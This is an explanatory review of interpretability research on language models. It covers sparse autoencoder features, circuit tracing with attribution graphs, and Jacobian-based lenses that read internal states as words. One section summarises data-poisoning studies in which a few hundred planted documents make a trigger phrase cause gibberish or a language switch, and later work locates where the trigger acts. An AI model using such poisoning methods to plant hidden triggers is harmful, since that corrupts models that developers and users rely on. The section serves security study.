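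The results are more moderate on a combined score over all five kinds of reasoning. This score averages the share of reworded reasoning that a feature detects and the share of misleading passages that it ignores, so a feature that never activated would score 50%. The two single-token SAEs scored 46.6% and 25.9%, and three versions of the SAE with both training goals scored between 59.2% and 64.0%. Longer stretches evidently help a feature follow meaning across different wordings, but even the best of these three versions is far from reliable. The tests also recorded features while the model read prepared passages, and a feature might behave differently when the model is solving a problem itself.

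### Phrases planted in training

Researchers can also plant a trigger, which lets them choose what a phrase does instead of having to discover it, as in the experiments above. They add documents to the training data in which a certain phrase always precedes a certain behavior. Security researchers study such triggers because someone could plant one in text that developers collect from the web. These experiments also show that a phrase can become a lexical trigger with little training. The behaviors described here, producing nonsense and switching language, are harmless.

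*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, is the largest of these experiments. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data in which a trigger phrase preceded random tokens. They measured how much the phrase raised the perplexity of a model's output. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, and is low for ordinary prose and very high for nonsense. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably worse text.

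The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the trigger did not work with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet needed no more examples of the trigger. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

Researchers had previously assumed that the number of poisoned documents would have to grow with the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) planted the same behavior by poisoning 0.1% of the data. For the 13-billion-parameter model in the later study by Souly and colleagues, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the length they used. The 2024 models produced nonsense for up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger, and behaved like unaltered models when it was absent.

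Souly and colleagues also trained a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many examples the model had seen, rather than on their share of the data. The model generally did not switch after similar-looking phrases. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the trigger's effect.

A few hundred examples can thus be enough to make a phrase control a model's output, if they all pair the phrase with the same kind of output. Ordinary words rarely get such uniform training. "Bank", for example, appears in many documents with different text after it, so training pushes the model to learn how the word's meaning depends on context.

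### Where the model recognizes a planted phrase

Planted phrases are also convenient for finding where in a model a trigger is recognized, because the link between the phrase and its effect is known in advance. A group at the French research institute Inria studied the Gaperon models, whose developers planted two three-word Latin phrases during training. One phrase makes the model switch from English to French, and the other makes it switch from English to German.

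In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared each real trigger phrase with ten invented Latin phrases that had the same number of tokens per word. They copied activations from runs with the real trigger into runs with an invented phrase, in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Information about the trigger formed early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers.

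They then listed the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger, and the ten that mattered most when the preceding text was in French or German without the trigger. Between three and six heads appeared on both lists, depending on the model and language, while two random lists would usually share none. The trigger therefore seems to work partly through components the model already uses to choose its output language. Removing the shared heads harmed the model's predictions of German text much more than removing random heads did. For French, removing them had no significant effect in the two larger models, perhaps because those models had seen so much French that they could produce it through other components.

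Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model more closely in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* by changing the phrase itself. The tokenizer splits each of its three words into three pieces. The phrase succeeded 98.9% of the time in its original order and about 96% of the time in four of the five other word orders. Only the complete reversal did much worse, at 69.8%. When they shuffled all nine pieces, the model preferred French on only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact phrase. The trigger evidently depends on the order of the pieces within each word, and much less on the order of the words.

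This pattern fits the way early layers combine word pieces. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that attention heads first assemble each Latin word and then add the three words together at the last position. To find where this happens, they replaced the phrase's embeddings with random noise and restored the original vector at the last position, one layer at a time. The preference for French returned gradually as they moved the restoration from layer 3 to layer 7 of the model's 32. No single head contributed more than about 3%.

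The exact layers depend on what replaces the phrase. Restoring the vector at layer 3 brought back 47% of the effect when the researchers replaced the phrase with common English words, compared with 1% when they used noise. They think the noise disrupted the heads in the following layers, which could then no longer assemble the phrase.

After the early layers, the trigger becomes hard to detect. The group trained linear probes to tell French from English at each layer. In layers 17 to 26, the probes classified the vector at the last position as English, although the model was about to write French. Replacing that vector with one from a run without an intact trigger still prevented the switch to French, so the original vector carried the necessary information in a form that the probes missed. In the last layer, the MLP turned this information into higher scores for French words and accounted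 for about 62% of the total effect.

The group describes the hidden signal as orthogonal to the model's direction for French, but their evidence for this is limited. They trained the probes on only 30 pairs of sentences. As they point out, the pairs did not give a consistent direction for French in layers 16 to 29, so there was no stable direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. The replacement experiment is also less surprising than it sounds, because the phrase came at the end of the prompt, and the vector they replaced was therefore the one the model uses to predict the next word.

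The two studies' findings also differ for the later layers. In the same model, Lasnier and colleagues found that the French trigger and ordinary French context shared three prominent heads in layers 27 and 30. Kulumba and colleagues found no clear contribution from any component between layer 8 and the last layer, apart from an unstable one from attention in layer 17. The difference may come from the methods, since one study used invented phrases as its comparison and the other used noise, and they measured the switch to French differently. The model had been trained on so little German that the results for the German trigger were too noisy to interpret, so they can't resolve the difference.

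## Tracing how words in a prompt lead to an answer

The experiments on planted Latin phrases located the layers where a trigger takes effect, but they didn't show what the activity in between represents. Circuit tracing is an attempt to identify the intermediate steps for a single prompt. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram that shows which features are active, how much each contributes to later ones, and how they lead to a particular output token. Anthropic published the best-known version in two companion papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

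### Building an attribution graph

An SAE rewrites a vector at one point in the model but doesn't reproduce the computation that led to it. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features can replace the layer's neurons. Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. About 235 of its features were active at each token.

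Tracing a prompt then takes five steps:

1. Replace the model's MLP layers with the transcoder. In a smaller research model with 18 layers, this "replacement model" chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts.
2. Correct the replacement for the prompt in question. The researchers copy the attention patterns from the original run and add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The output now matches the original exactly, by construction.
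3. Compute the connections. With attention fixed, the input to a feature is a simple sum, in which each earlier feature contributes its activation times a weight.
4. Prune the graph to the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and 20% of the behavior explained. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand.
5. Test the result by suppressing or swapping groups of features in the original model.

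Suppose a "large" feature receives 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 from a "small" feature, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from an "opposite" feature and −0.3 from an error node. The sum is 1.9, which is above the threshold of 1, so the "large" feature is active. Without the "small" feature, the sum would be 0.9 and the "large" feature would be inactive. To measure influence, the method takes the absolute values of the three inputs and converts them into shares of 40%, 48% and 12%. If the "large" feature supplies half the input to the output "big", the influence of "small" along this path is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%.

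The last step is necessary because the replacement model may reach the same output in a different way than the original model. In the 18-layer model, a feature's influence on later features in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating it in the original model. Predictions of a change's effects were fairly good a few layers after the change but much worse many layers later.

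Suppression is also a weak test by itself. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), suppression occurred almost every time, whether the intervention targeted labeled or random features. Swapping is more informative because random damage is unlikely to produce the specific answer the graph predicts.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the unfinished sentence *The opposite of "small" is "* and its French and Chinese equivalents. The model answered "big", "grand" and "大".

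All three graphs begin with features for the particular words in the prompt. In French, for example, the model first combines the pieces of "contraire". These features then activate others that respond in many languages. Some represent small size at the word for "small", and others represent a request for an opposite at the end of the prompt. Both lead to shared features for saying "large". At the same time, language-specific features, such as one for an opening quotation mark in French, help select the word in the right language.

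The researchers tested the three parts by replacing one at a time:

| Part | Where its features are active | What replaced them | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation (opposite) | Middle layers, last token | Synonym features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand (small) | Early layers, the word for "small" | Heat features from an English prompt about "hot" | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
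| Language | First few layers, last token | Language features from another prompt | The opposite of "small" in the other language |

The first two swaps are strong evidence that the parts are shared, because features taken from an English prompt produced correct French and Chinese answers. But the synonym features had to be about four times as active as in their original prompt before the answer changed, and the researchers set them to six times their original activity.

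Many other features at "small" and "hot" seemed to respond only to the word itself. Lindsey and colleagues chose the size and heat features because they had the most influence on the answer. So "small" activates some features tied to the English word and others that "petit" and "小" also activate.

Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. A feature can evidently respond to the same idea in every language but matter for the answer in only some of them.

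Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual, with English as the default output. The shared "say large" features often promote the English words more strongly than the French or Chinese ones. The English quotation-mark features work partly by suppressing other features that would otherwise suppress "large" in English.

The graphs also leave out a central step. The "opposite" features seem to lead to "large" by changing where attention heads attend, but the method can't explain that change because it copies the attention patterns from the original run. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen, et al., 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns through pairs of interacting features.

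Lindsey and colleagues tested whether the finding extends beyond a few prompts by comparing the features active on paragraphs with those active on their translations. The features overlapped most in the middle layers. The overlap was larger in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested whether this sharing of features between languages depends on English. They trained 12-layer models on five languages, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text, and another on the four languages other than English. In all of these models, the middle layers had the most multilingual features, so the sharing doesn't require a dominant language. Four-layer models trained on simple stories did not show the pattern. Arabic words were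 often split into small fragments, and reassembling them took up most of the first layers.

### A concept that no word in the prompt names

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The word "Texas" isn't in the prompt, but in the graph the Dallas features activate a group of Texas features. These and features for saying a capital then activate features for saying "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

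The graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to "Austin", alongside the two-step route. The label "Texas" is loose, since one feature in the group normally responds to text about law and government in the state. "Dallas" also activates that feature, at least in this context.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues traced circuits through neurons, which avoids error nodes because neurons are part of the model itself. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences to find a circuit and 40 more pairs to test it.

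They scored each run by *m*, the output score of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one, and defined

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(none)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(none))

where *m*(circuit) is the result when everything outside the circuit is set to its average activation, and *m*(none) the result when the circuit is averaged as well. If *m* is 4 for the full model, 0 with everything averaged and 3.8 for the circuit alone, faithfulness is 0.95. They also applied the formula after removing only the circuit. In that case a good circuit scores close to 0, because little of the behavior should remain.

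Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the entries in the MLP layers' output vectors, which earlier comparisons had used. They were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits until the researchers switched to estimating each neuron's contribution with RelP, a method that replaces the model's non-linear steps with linear approximations when working backward from the output. With RelP, about 200 neurons came close to a perfect score on both measures. However, a circuit needed around 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

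The group also repeated the Dallas example, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Tracing selected 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked by hand 23 with meaningful descriptions. They sorted these into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku, but the resemblance is less striking because the hand-picked set leaves out more than 90% of the circuit. Some of the labels also fit loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the description of one of the three "say Austin" neurons is about words ending in "un".

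Steering gave better evidence, since changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. In most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

### Why a feature for a word may not produce the word

The automatic description of that neuron, "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals", gives the input that activates it. The neuron makes the model name a capital. Ameisen and colleagues call features that respond to particular tokens "input features" and features that promote particular tokens "output features".

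In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured both roles for 100 random SAE features in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They used the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that each feature's decoder direction favors most. A feature's input score is the share of its top activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplified the feature while the model continued the phrase "In my experience," and measured how probable the highest-ranked token on the list became.

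A feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B had an input score of 0.82 for forms of "primary" but an output score of almost zero. When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if it had just read "primary". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When they amplified it to a suitable strength, the model wrote about a girl whose hair was a mess.

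Input features were common in the first half of the layers and output features in the last third. Few features scored high on both, and even those tended to promote words that often appear with the word they responded to. For example, amplifying a feature for "contact" produced "lenses".

Some late features lower the score of the word they seem to represent. Lindsey and colleagues found one that is active when "Austin" is the likely next token but reduces that token's score. They suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence.

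This distinction matters when choosing features for steering. Arad and colleagues report that removing features with low output scores made SAE steering two to three times as effective on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, compared with the scores in the original AxBench paper. Their own rerun without the filter already scored higher than the original, and filtering raised that score from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another. Prompting alone scored about 1.07. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that the features whose activity correlates best with a behavior are not the best ones for steering it.

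Two features can respond to similar text and promote similar words, yet affect the model's answer differently. In the May 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that are active when a Claude model processes a question about the color of grass. Both respond to "green" in computer code and directly promote words for green. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

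The two features had different effects because they connect to different later features. The effective one leads to features for naming colors, including one for saying "green". The second leads to features for hex codes, the strings of digits and letters that specify colors on web pages. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting the second feature did change the answer, from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

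To rank a feature's connections, they used a measure from Ameisen and colleagues:

strength = *V* × E[*ab*] / E[*b*]

Here *V* is the fixed weight from the earlier feature to the later one, *a* and *b* are their activations, and E is the average over many texts. The fraction is the earlier feature's average activation, weighted by the later one's. If the fraction is 3 and *V* is 0.5, the strength is 1.5. If the two features are never active together, the strength is 0 however large *V* is. This correction removes the many connections that exist only because the model's feature directions overlap.

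Goel and colleagues then assembled ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and 0.5 is the score expected from guessing. It scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activate each feature, and 0.381 when it also saw the downstream connections. Adding the words that each feature directly promotes lowered the score to 0.355. The connections appear to help, but the size of the improvement is uncertain with only ten groups. With only the activating texts, which people normally use to label features, the model did hardly better than guessing.

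### How far a graph can be trusted

Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. These cases are evidence that a mechanism exists in some contexts, but they don't show how common it is.

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features and tokens rather than error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that come from features or tokens, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens. A representative graph from the 18-layer model scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. The replacement score is lower because errors accumulate along a path. For example, two steps with 80% coverage each give 64% coverage together. *Cross-Layer TopK*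 (2026) reports 0.90 and 0.62 for a newer transcoder, but the comparison is rough because the models and prompts differ.

Error nodes can also make up much of a graph. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a request written with scrambled capital letters, almost every node on those words was an error node. Words in unusual spellings may therefore be the hardest to trace, even though they are a natural test of whether a feature responds to the concept.

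Even a good graph describes only one prompt. In a review on Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers from several organizations call such graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. The features a model uses may also change from prompt to prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve, so the transcoder they used has no general "say 'during'" feature.

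Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how much circuits vary between examples of the same task. They tested six tasks, from addition to science questions, in models from three families. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of neurons that contributed most as the circuit. Neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples typically made up only about 4% of each example's circuit. For attention heads and whole MLP layers, the figure was between 78% and 89%, but those circuits were much the same for every task. SAE features in Gemma-2-2B were only slightly more consistent than neurons.

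This doesn't necessarily contradict Arora's result. Ten percent of the neurons is at least 23,000, far more than 200, but many of them probably contribute very little. Li and Subramani also found that removing a task's few recurring neurons usually damaged that task much more than other tasks. A small core of neurons can control a behavior even if most of the activity on any one prompt is specific to that prompt. However, two methods of estimating contributions selected largely different neurons for the same task, so which neurons make up the core also depends on the method.

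Rewording a prompt seems to change the larger components less. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traced how models rate texts and found that rewording the instruction changed the circuit about as much as using a different sample of texts. In one case, the circuits for the original and reworded prompts shared 75% of their connections, compared with 65% to 70% for circuits from two halves of the same data.

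*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compared graphs for concepts such as toxicity and sentiment, using 100 prompts per concept. The graphs for each concept shared a core of features but differed in the rest. The paper had selected those features because they predicted the concept well, so they were likely to recur more often than random ones. The core was most stable for toxicity and sentiment, where it consisted of a few features for specific words, and less stable for reasoning.

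## Reading internal states back as words

An attribution graph is readable only once its features have labels, but another family of methods doesn't need them. These methods take an internal state, such as the residual stream vector at one token, and rank the entries in the model's vocabulary by how strongly the state favors them. The highest-ranked words often include some that don't appear in the text.

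### The logit lens

The logit lens, which Cho's and Arad's groups used in their tests of SAE features, is the simplest of these methods. For the vector **h** at some layer, it computes

logit lens(**h**) = softmax(W norm(**h**))

Here W is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the rescaling the model applies just before W. The result is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing to the stream.

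*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the machine-learning site Hugging Face, tries this on the 34-layer model Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Of the layers it covers, the lower ones have "been", "not" and "a" as their top words. The words "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

The model may not have identified the spider before layer 26, or it may have done so earlier in a form the lens couldn't read. The second is possible because later layers can change the direction that represents a word. Suppose the stream has two entries, and the unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "been". An early layer represents the spider as (0, 1), and later layers subtract this vector and add (1, 0). The logit lens ranks "been" first at the early layer, even though the model will end up ranking "spider" first.

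### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic correct for this by estimating what the later layers do to a vector on average. A small change to the vector at layer ℓ and position t carries through the remaining layers and alters the final vectors at that position and all later ones. If the change is small enough, its effect on the final vector at position t′ is roughly a matrix, called the Jacobian, multiplied by the change. Each entry of the Jacobian is the rate at which one entry of the final vector changes with one entry of the earlier vector.

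The group averages the Jacobian over positions and over a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each:

Jℓ = average of ∂**h**(final, t′) / ∂**h**(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t

J-lens(**h**) = softmax(W norm(Jℓ **h**))

Each layer has its own matrix Jℓ. The product W Jℓ has one row per vocabulary entry, so every token has its own vector at every layer. The further a state extends along a token's vector, the higher that token ranks. If Jℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens. In the toy example, Jℓ turns (0, 1) into (1, 0), so the J-lens correctly ranks "spider" first at the early layer. On the Gemma prompt, *J-Space* finds "spiders" at layer 21 with this method, several layers before anything similar appears with the logit lens.

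The averaging is necessary because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes what a state tends to make the model say with effects specific to that prompt. Suppose that strengthening a spider direction raises the score of "8" by 2 in the one prompt out of 1,000 that asks about legs, and raises the score of "spider" by 0.3 in 100 of the 1,000. The average effect is 0.002 for "8" and 0.03 for "spider", so the direction counts mainly as "spider". Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call this averaging the conceptual heart of the method. Averaging doesn't remove associations that hold in most contexts, so a word can rank high just because it often follows from the concept.

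The method needs fewer than a thousand prompts. With only ten, it did better than the older lenses, probably because each prompt contains more than 8,000 pairs of positions to average over.

One of those older methods, the tuned lens, also fits a linear map for each layer, but trains it to match the model's final prediction. On a prompt where the model must think of Mars to reach the answer "red", the J-lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens gives "red" from layer 38 onward (the paper rescales layer numbers to 0–100). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains the difference in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. A trained map learns what usually accompanies a state, including what later layers will compute from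 it. The Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to set off that further processing, so it stays closer to what the state already contains.

Nanda also points out that most of the measured gain over the logit lens comes from including later positions. For example, "basketball" is unlikely to come right after "Michael Jordan" but may well appear later in the text.

Gurnee's group compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires the model to infer a known word that does not appear in the prompt and is not the next token. The J-lens found that word most reliably in all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was small in two of them.

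### Counting to five

The group illustrates the method with the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply". Claude Sonnet 4.5 responds only by counting to five. In the middle layers, "halfway" and "done" rank high as the count proceeds, although neither word is in the prompt or the output. The words "thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness" also rank high. In the last few layers, the next number or punctuation mark replaces these words.

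The words about introspection are less surprising, since the prompt asks for introspection. "Halfway" is more interesting because it describes the model's progress through the task. But the lens produces a ranked list of words for every layer at every position, and the researchers chose which words to track. Anyone who searches that many lists will find some suggestive words. Testing whether the model uses a word requires changing that word's internal representation and checking whether the model's output changes.

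### Swapping one word for another

The group's main intervention exchanges two words by measuring how far the state extends along each word's J-lens vector, swapping the two amounts and leaving the rest of the state unchanged. For example, if the vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, a state that extends 3 units along "spider" and 0.5 along "ant" will extend 0.5 along "spider" and 3 along "ant" after the swap.

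For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this changes Sonnet's answer from 8 to 6. The method also works on a planned rhyme. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model was going to end the next line with "the coming fight", and the lens already showed "fight" at the start of that line. Swapping "fight" for "light" at every position changed the ending to "the morning light", so the planned word had influenced the word before it. When a Chinese prompt asks for the opposite of "small", the English words "big" and "bigger" rank high in the middle layers. Swapping them for "long" and "longer" changes the answer to the Chinese character for "long". This agrees with the circuit traces of the same question in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

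Across 50 questions with one unspoken step, the swap produced the intended answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In Sonnet, swapping the unspoken word took effect earlier than swapping the answers themselves, by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model identifies the animal before it retrieves the number of legs. If the swap instead changed the answer directly, because the vector for "spider" overlapped with the vector for "8", both swaps should work at the same depth.

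The same swap can also work for different questions. Swapping "France" and "China" made the model give China's capital, language and continent when asked about France. But countries were the most successful of four categories, accounting for 42 of the 76 successes in 192 trials. Swapping number words never worked at normal strength. Doubling the strength raised the total number of successes to 101. Failures were most common where the original word's vector was weak before the swap. The model may represent those concepts in directions that don't match any single word, or it may not use such a representation for the task.

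The group also tested how much of a concept's effect depends on these word vectors. For 90 questions, they measured a direction for the unspoken concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied it, without using the lens. They split this direction into a combination of up to 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The word vectors typically explained 10% to 15% of the variance, yet swapping that part redirected 61% of the answers. Swapping the remainder redirected 28%, but this fell to 6% when the researchers also held the concept's word vectors at their original values. The remainder therefore seems to work mostly by influencing the word vectors in later layers.

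### A word can be present without being used

A high-ranking word may still have no effect on the task. In one experiment, Sonnet read a Spanish passage that didn't name its language. The researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question and gave the model several tasks:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
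| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the name of the language ranked high about equally often in every kind of task. The swap nearly always changed answers that required naming or reasoning about the language, but had little effect on the last two tasks. The model therefore has another source of information about the language when it writes. It may attend to the Spanish words in the passage.

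A model may also be using information when the matching word is missing from the readout. To break lines at a consistent width, for example, a model has to keep track of how many characters a line contains. While Sonnet was only continuing such a text, no numbers ranked high in the readout, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, number words appeared at 20 positions, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

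Instructions can also change the word without changing the rest of the representation. When the group told the model to imagine that some JavaScript was Python, "python" rose sharply in the ranking. A probe for real Python code, from which they had removed the word vectors, barely responded. The reverse happened with sentences in the past tense, where a similar probe for tense responded strongly but "past" stayed far down the ranking.

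Mentioning a concept can be enough to make its word appear in the readout much later. The group had models copy an unrelated sentence while the prompt told them to concentrate on a concept such as citrus fruits, and "orange" ranked first at some of the copied tokens. Naming the concept without any instruction worked almost as well. Telling the model not to think about the concept made little difference, but describing it as irrelevant to the task considerably reduced its presence.

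### Suppressing the strongest words

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest word vectors at every position over a range of layers. They left in any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal would not simply block its output. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on the questions with an unspoken step fell almost to zero.

They then compared fourteen tasks. Sonnet did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, classifying sentiment, judging grammar and finding answers in a passage. Its scores for summarizing, translating, writing sonnets, completing analogies and answering trivia questions fell well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5 with nothing removed. Its scores on school math problems fell much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

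Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve these word vectors. The trivia results don't fit that description well. Most of the tasks the model could still do well let it choose from given options or copy from a passage, while most of those it did worse on required it to come up with words itself. Some of the decline may therefore come from trouble retrieving words rather than from a loss of reasoning.

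### How much of a state the words cover

Gurnee's group defines the J-space as the set of states that can be built by adding a small number of J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. Without these limits, "the part of the state that consists of words" would be meaningless, because a vocabulary has more entries than the residual stream has dimensions, and all the J-lens vectors together can reconstruct almost any state.

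They chose 25 because, in the middle layers, adding more vectors typically improved the reconstruction no more than adding random directions did. At that size, the word vectors explained at most 10% more of the variance than the same number of random directions, so the lens does not capture most of what the state contains. The group also compared the J-lens vectors with SAE features. Excluding features that mainly promote the next token, at most about 15% of the features in any layer lined up closely with a few words. The others were mostly for syntax and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

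Related words can appear together in a readout's top 25 without each representing a separate idea. After Sonnet had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the top words included "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". After the first few animals, nearly all 80 on the list had ranked in the top 25 in at least one layer, including those the model had not yet read. With lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words already read appeared at a time, and one or two in any single layer. "Whale" in a readout may therefore mean only that the internal state is related to sea animals.

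The words are readable from about layer 38 to layer 92 on the scale of 100. In the first third of the model they are mostly noise, and after layer 92 they are mainly predictions of the next token. The early noise could be a weakness of the lens, since the average Jacobian spans many more layers there.

To check whether the model itself also changes around layer 38, the group blended the embeddings of two country names and placed the blend after text such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the model's internal state shifted smoothly as they changed the proportions. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This measurement did not use the lens, so it is independent evidence of a change in the model. The change happened over many layers, with the switch becoming steadily sharper between about layers 21 and 42.

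### Concepts without a single token

The J-lens can name only concepts that have their own vocabulary entry. "Blackmail" appears as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot", and a reader has to recognize "prompt" and "injection" as parts of one phrase. Early layers combine the pieces of a word into one representation, but the lens can describe that representation only with the tokens the model would output.

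The paper proposes two extensions. For the "template lens", Claude wrote short passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 common words and stop just before it. The vector for a word *w* is then

**t** = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(**μ**w − **μ**)

where **μ**w is the average state at the end of the passages for that word, **μ** is the average for all words, and Σ describes how the states vary. The small term λI keeps the calculation stable. Multiplying by the inverse gives less weight to directions in which states vary a great deal anyway. Under idealized assumptions, including that the states follow a normal distribution, this approximates what the J-lens would compute if the word were a single token.

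With these vectors, swapping "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. On 126 questions whose unspoken word was one to four tokens long, the J-lens did much worse on longer words, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes returns the answer instead of the unspoken word. A few of its words also ranked high on many unrelated texts, and the researchers removed them by hand.

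The "oracle lens" can produce phrases that nobody has listed in advance. It requires training two extra models, one to propose short phrases and one to convert them into template vectors. Training rewards the first model for phrases whose vectors add up to roughly the original state. When Haiku 4.5 was reading an email in a fictional blackmail scenario, one of the phrases was "personal leverage over him". Such phrases are easier to interpret than a list of separate words, but on average they account for only 31% of the variance in the model's responses, after an adjustment for directions that vary a lot.

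### Commentaries and reproductions

The word "workspace" in the paper's title comes from global workspace theory, according to which a thought is conscious when many processes in the brain can use it. Gurnee's group uses the theory as a functional comparison and takes no position on whether models have experiences. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory's account of the brain, find the parallels striking. They also list differences, including that the model has no body, no lasting memories of events and none of the feedback loops that sustain activity in the brain.

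Their questions led to a further experiment on what a word vector does. Sonnet read a sentence that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector in layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Removing it in layers 38 to 54 hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name another country. Vectors for the same word can evidently have different functions in different layers.

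Others have repeated parts of the work on open models. *JLence*, one developer's laptop reproduction on four Qwen and Gemma models with up to 9 billion parameters, reports that five of six main findings held. On a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the J-lens ranked "Paris" high many layers before the logit lens did. This is good evidence that the J-lens works at earlier layers than the logit lens. It only weakly supports the idea that the model identified France first without saying so, because the tower is in Paris.

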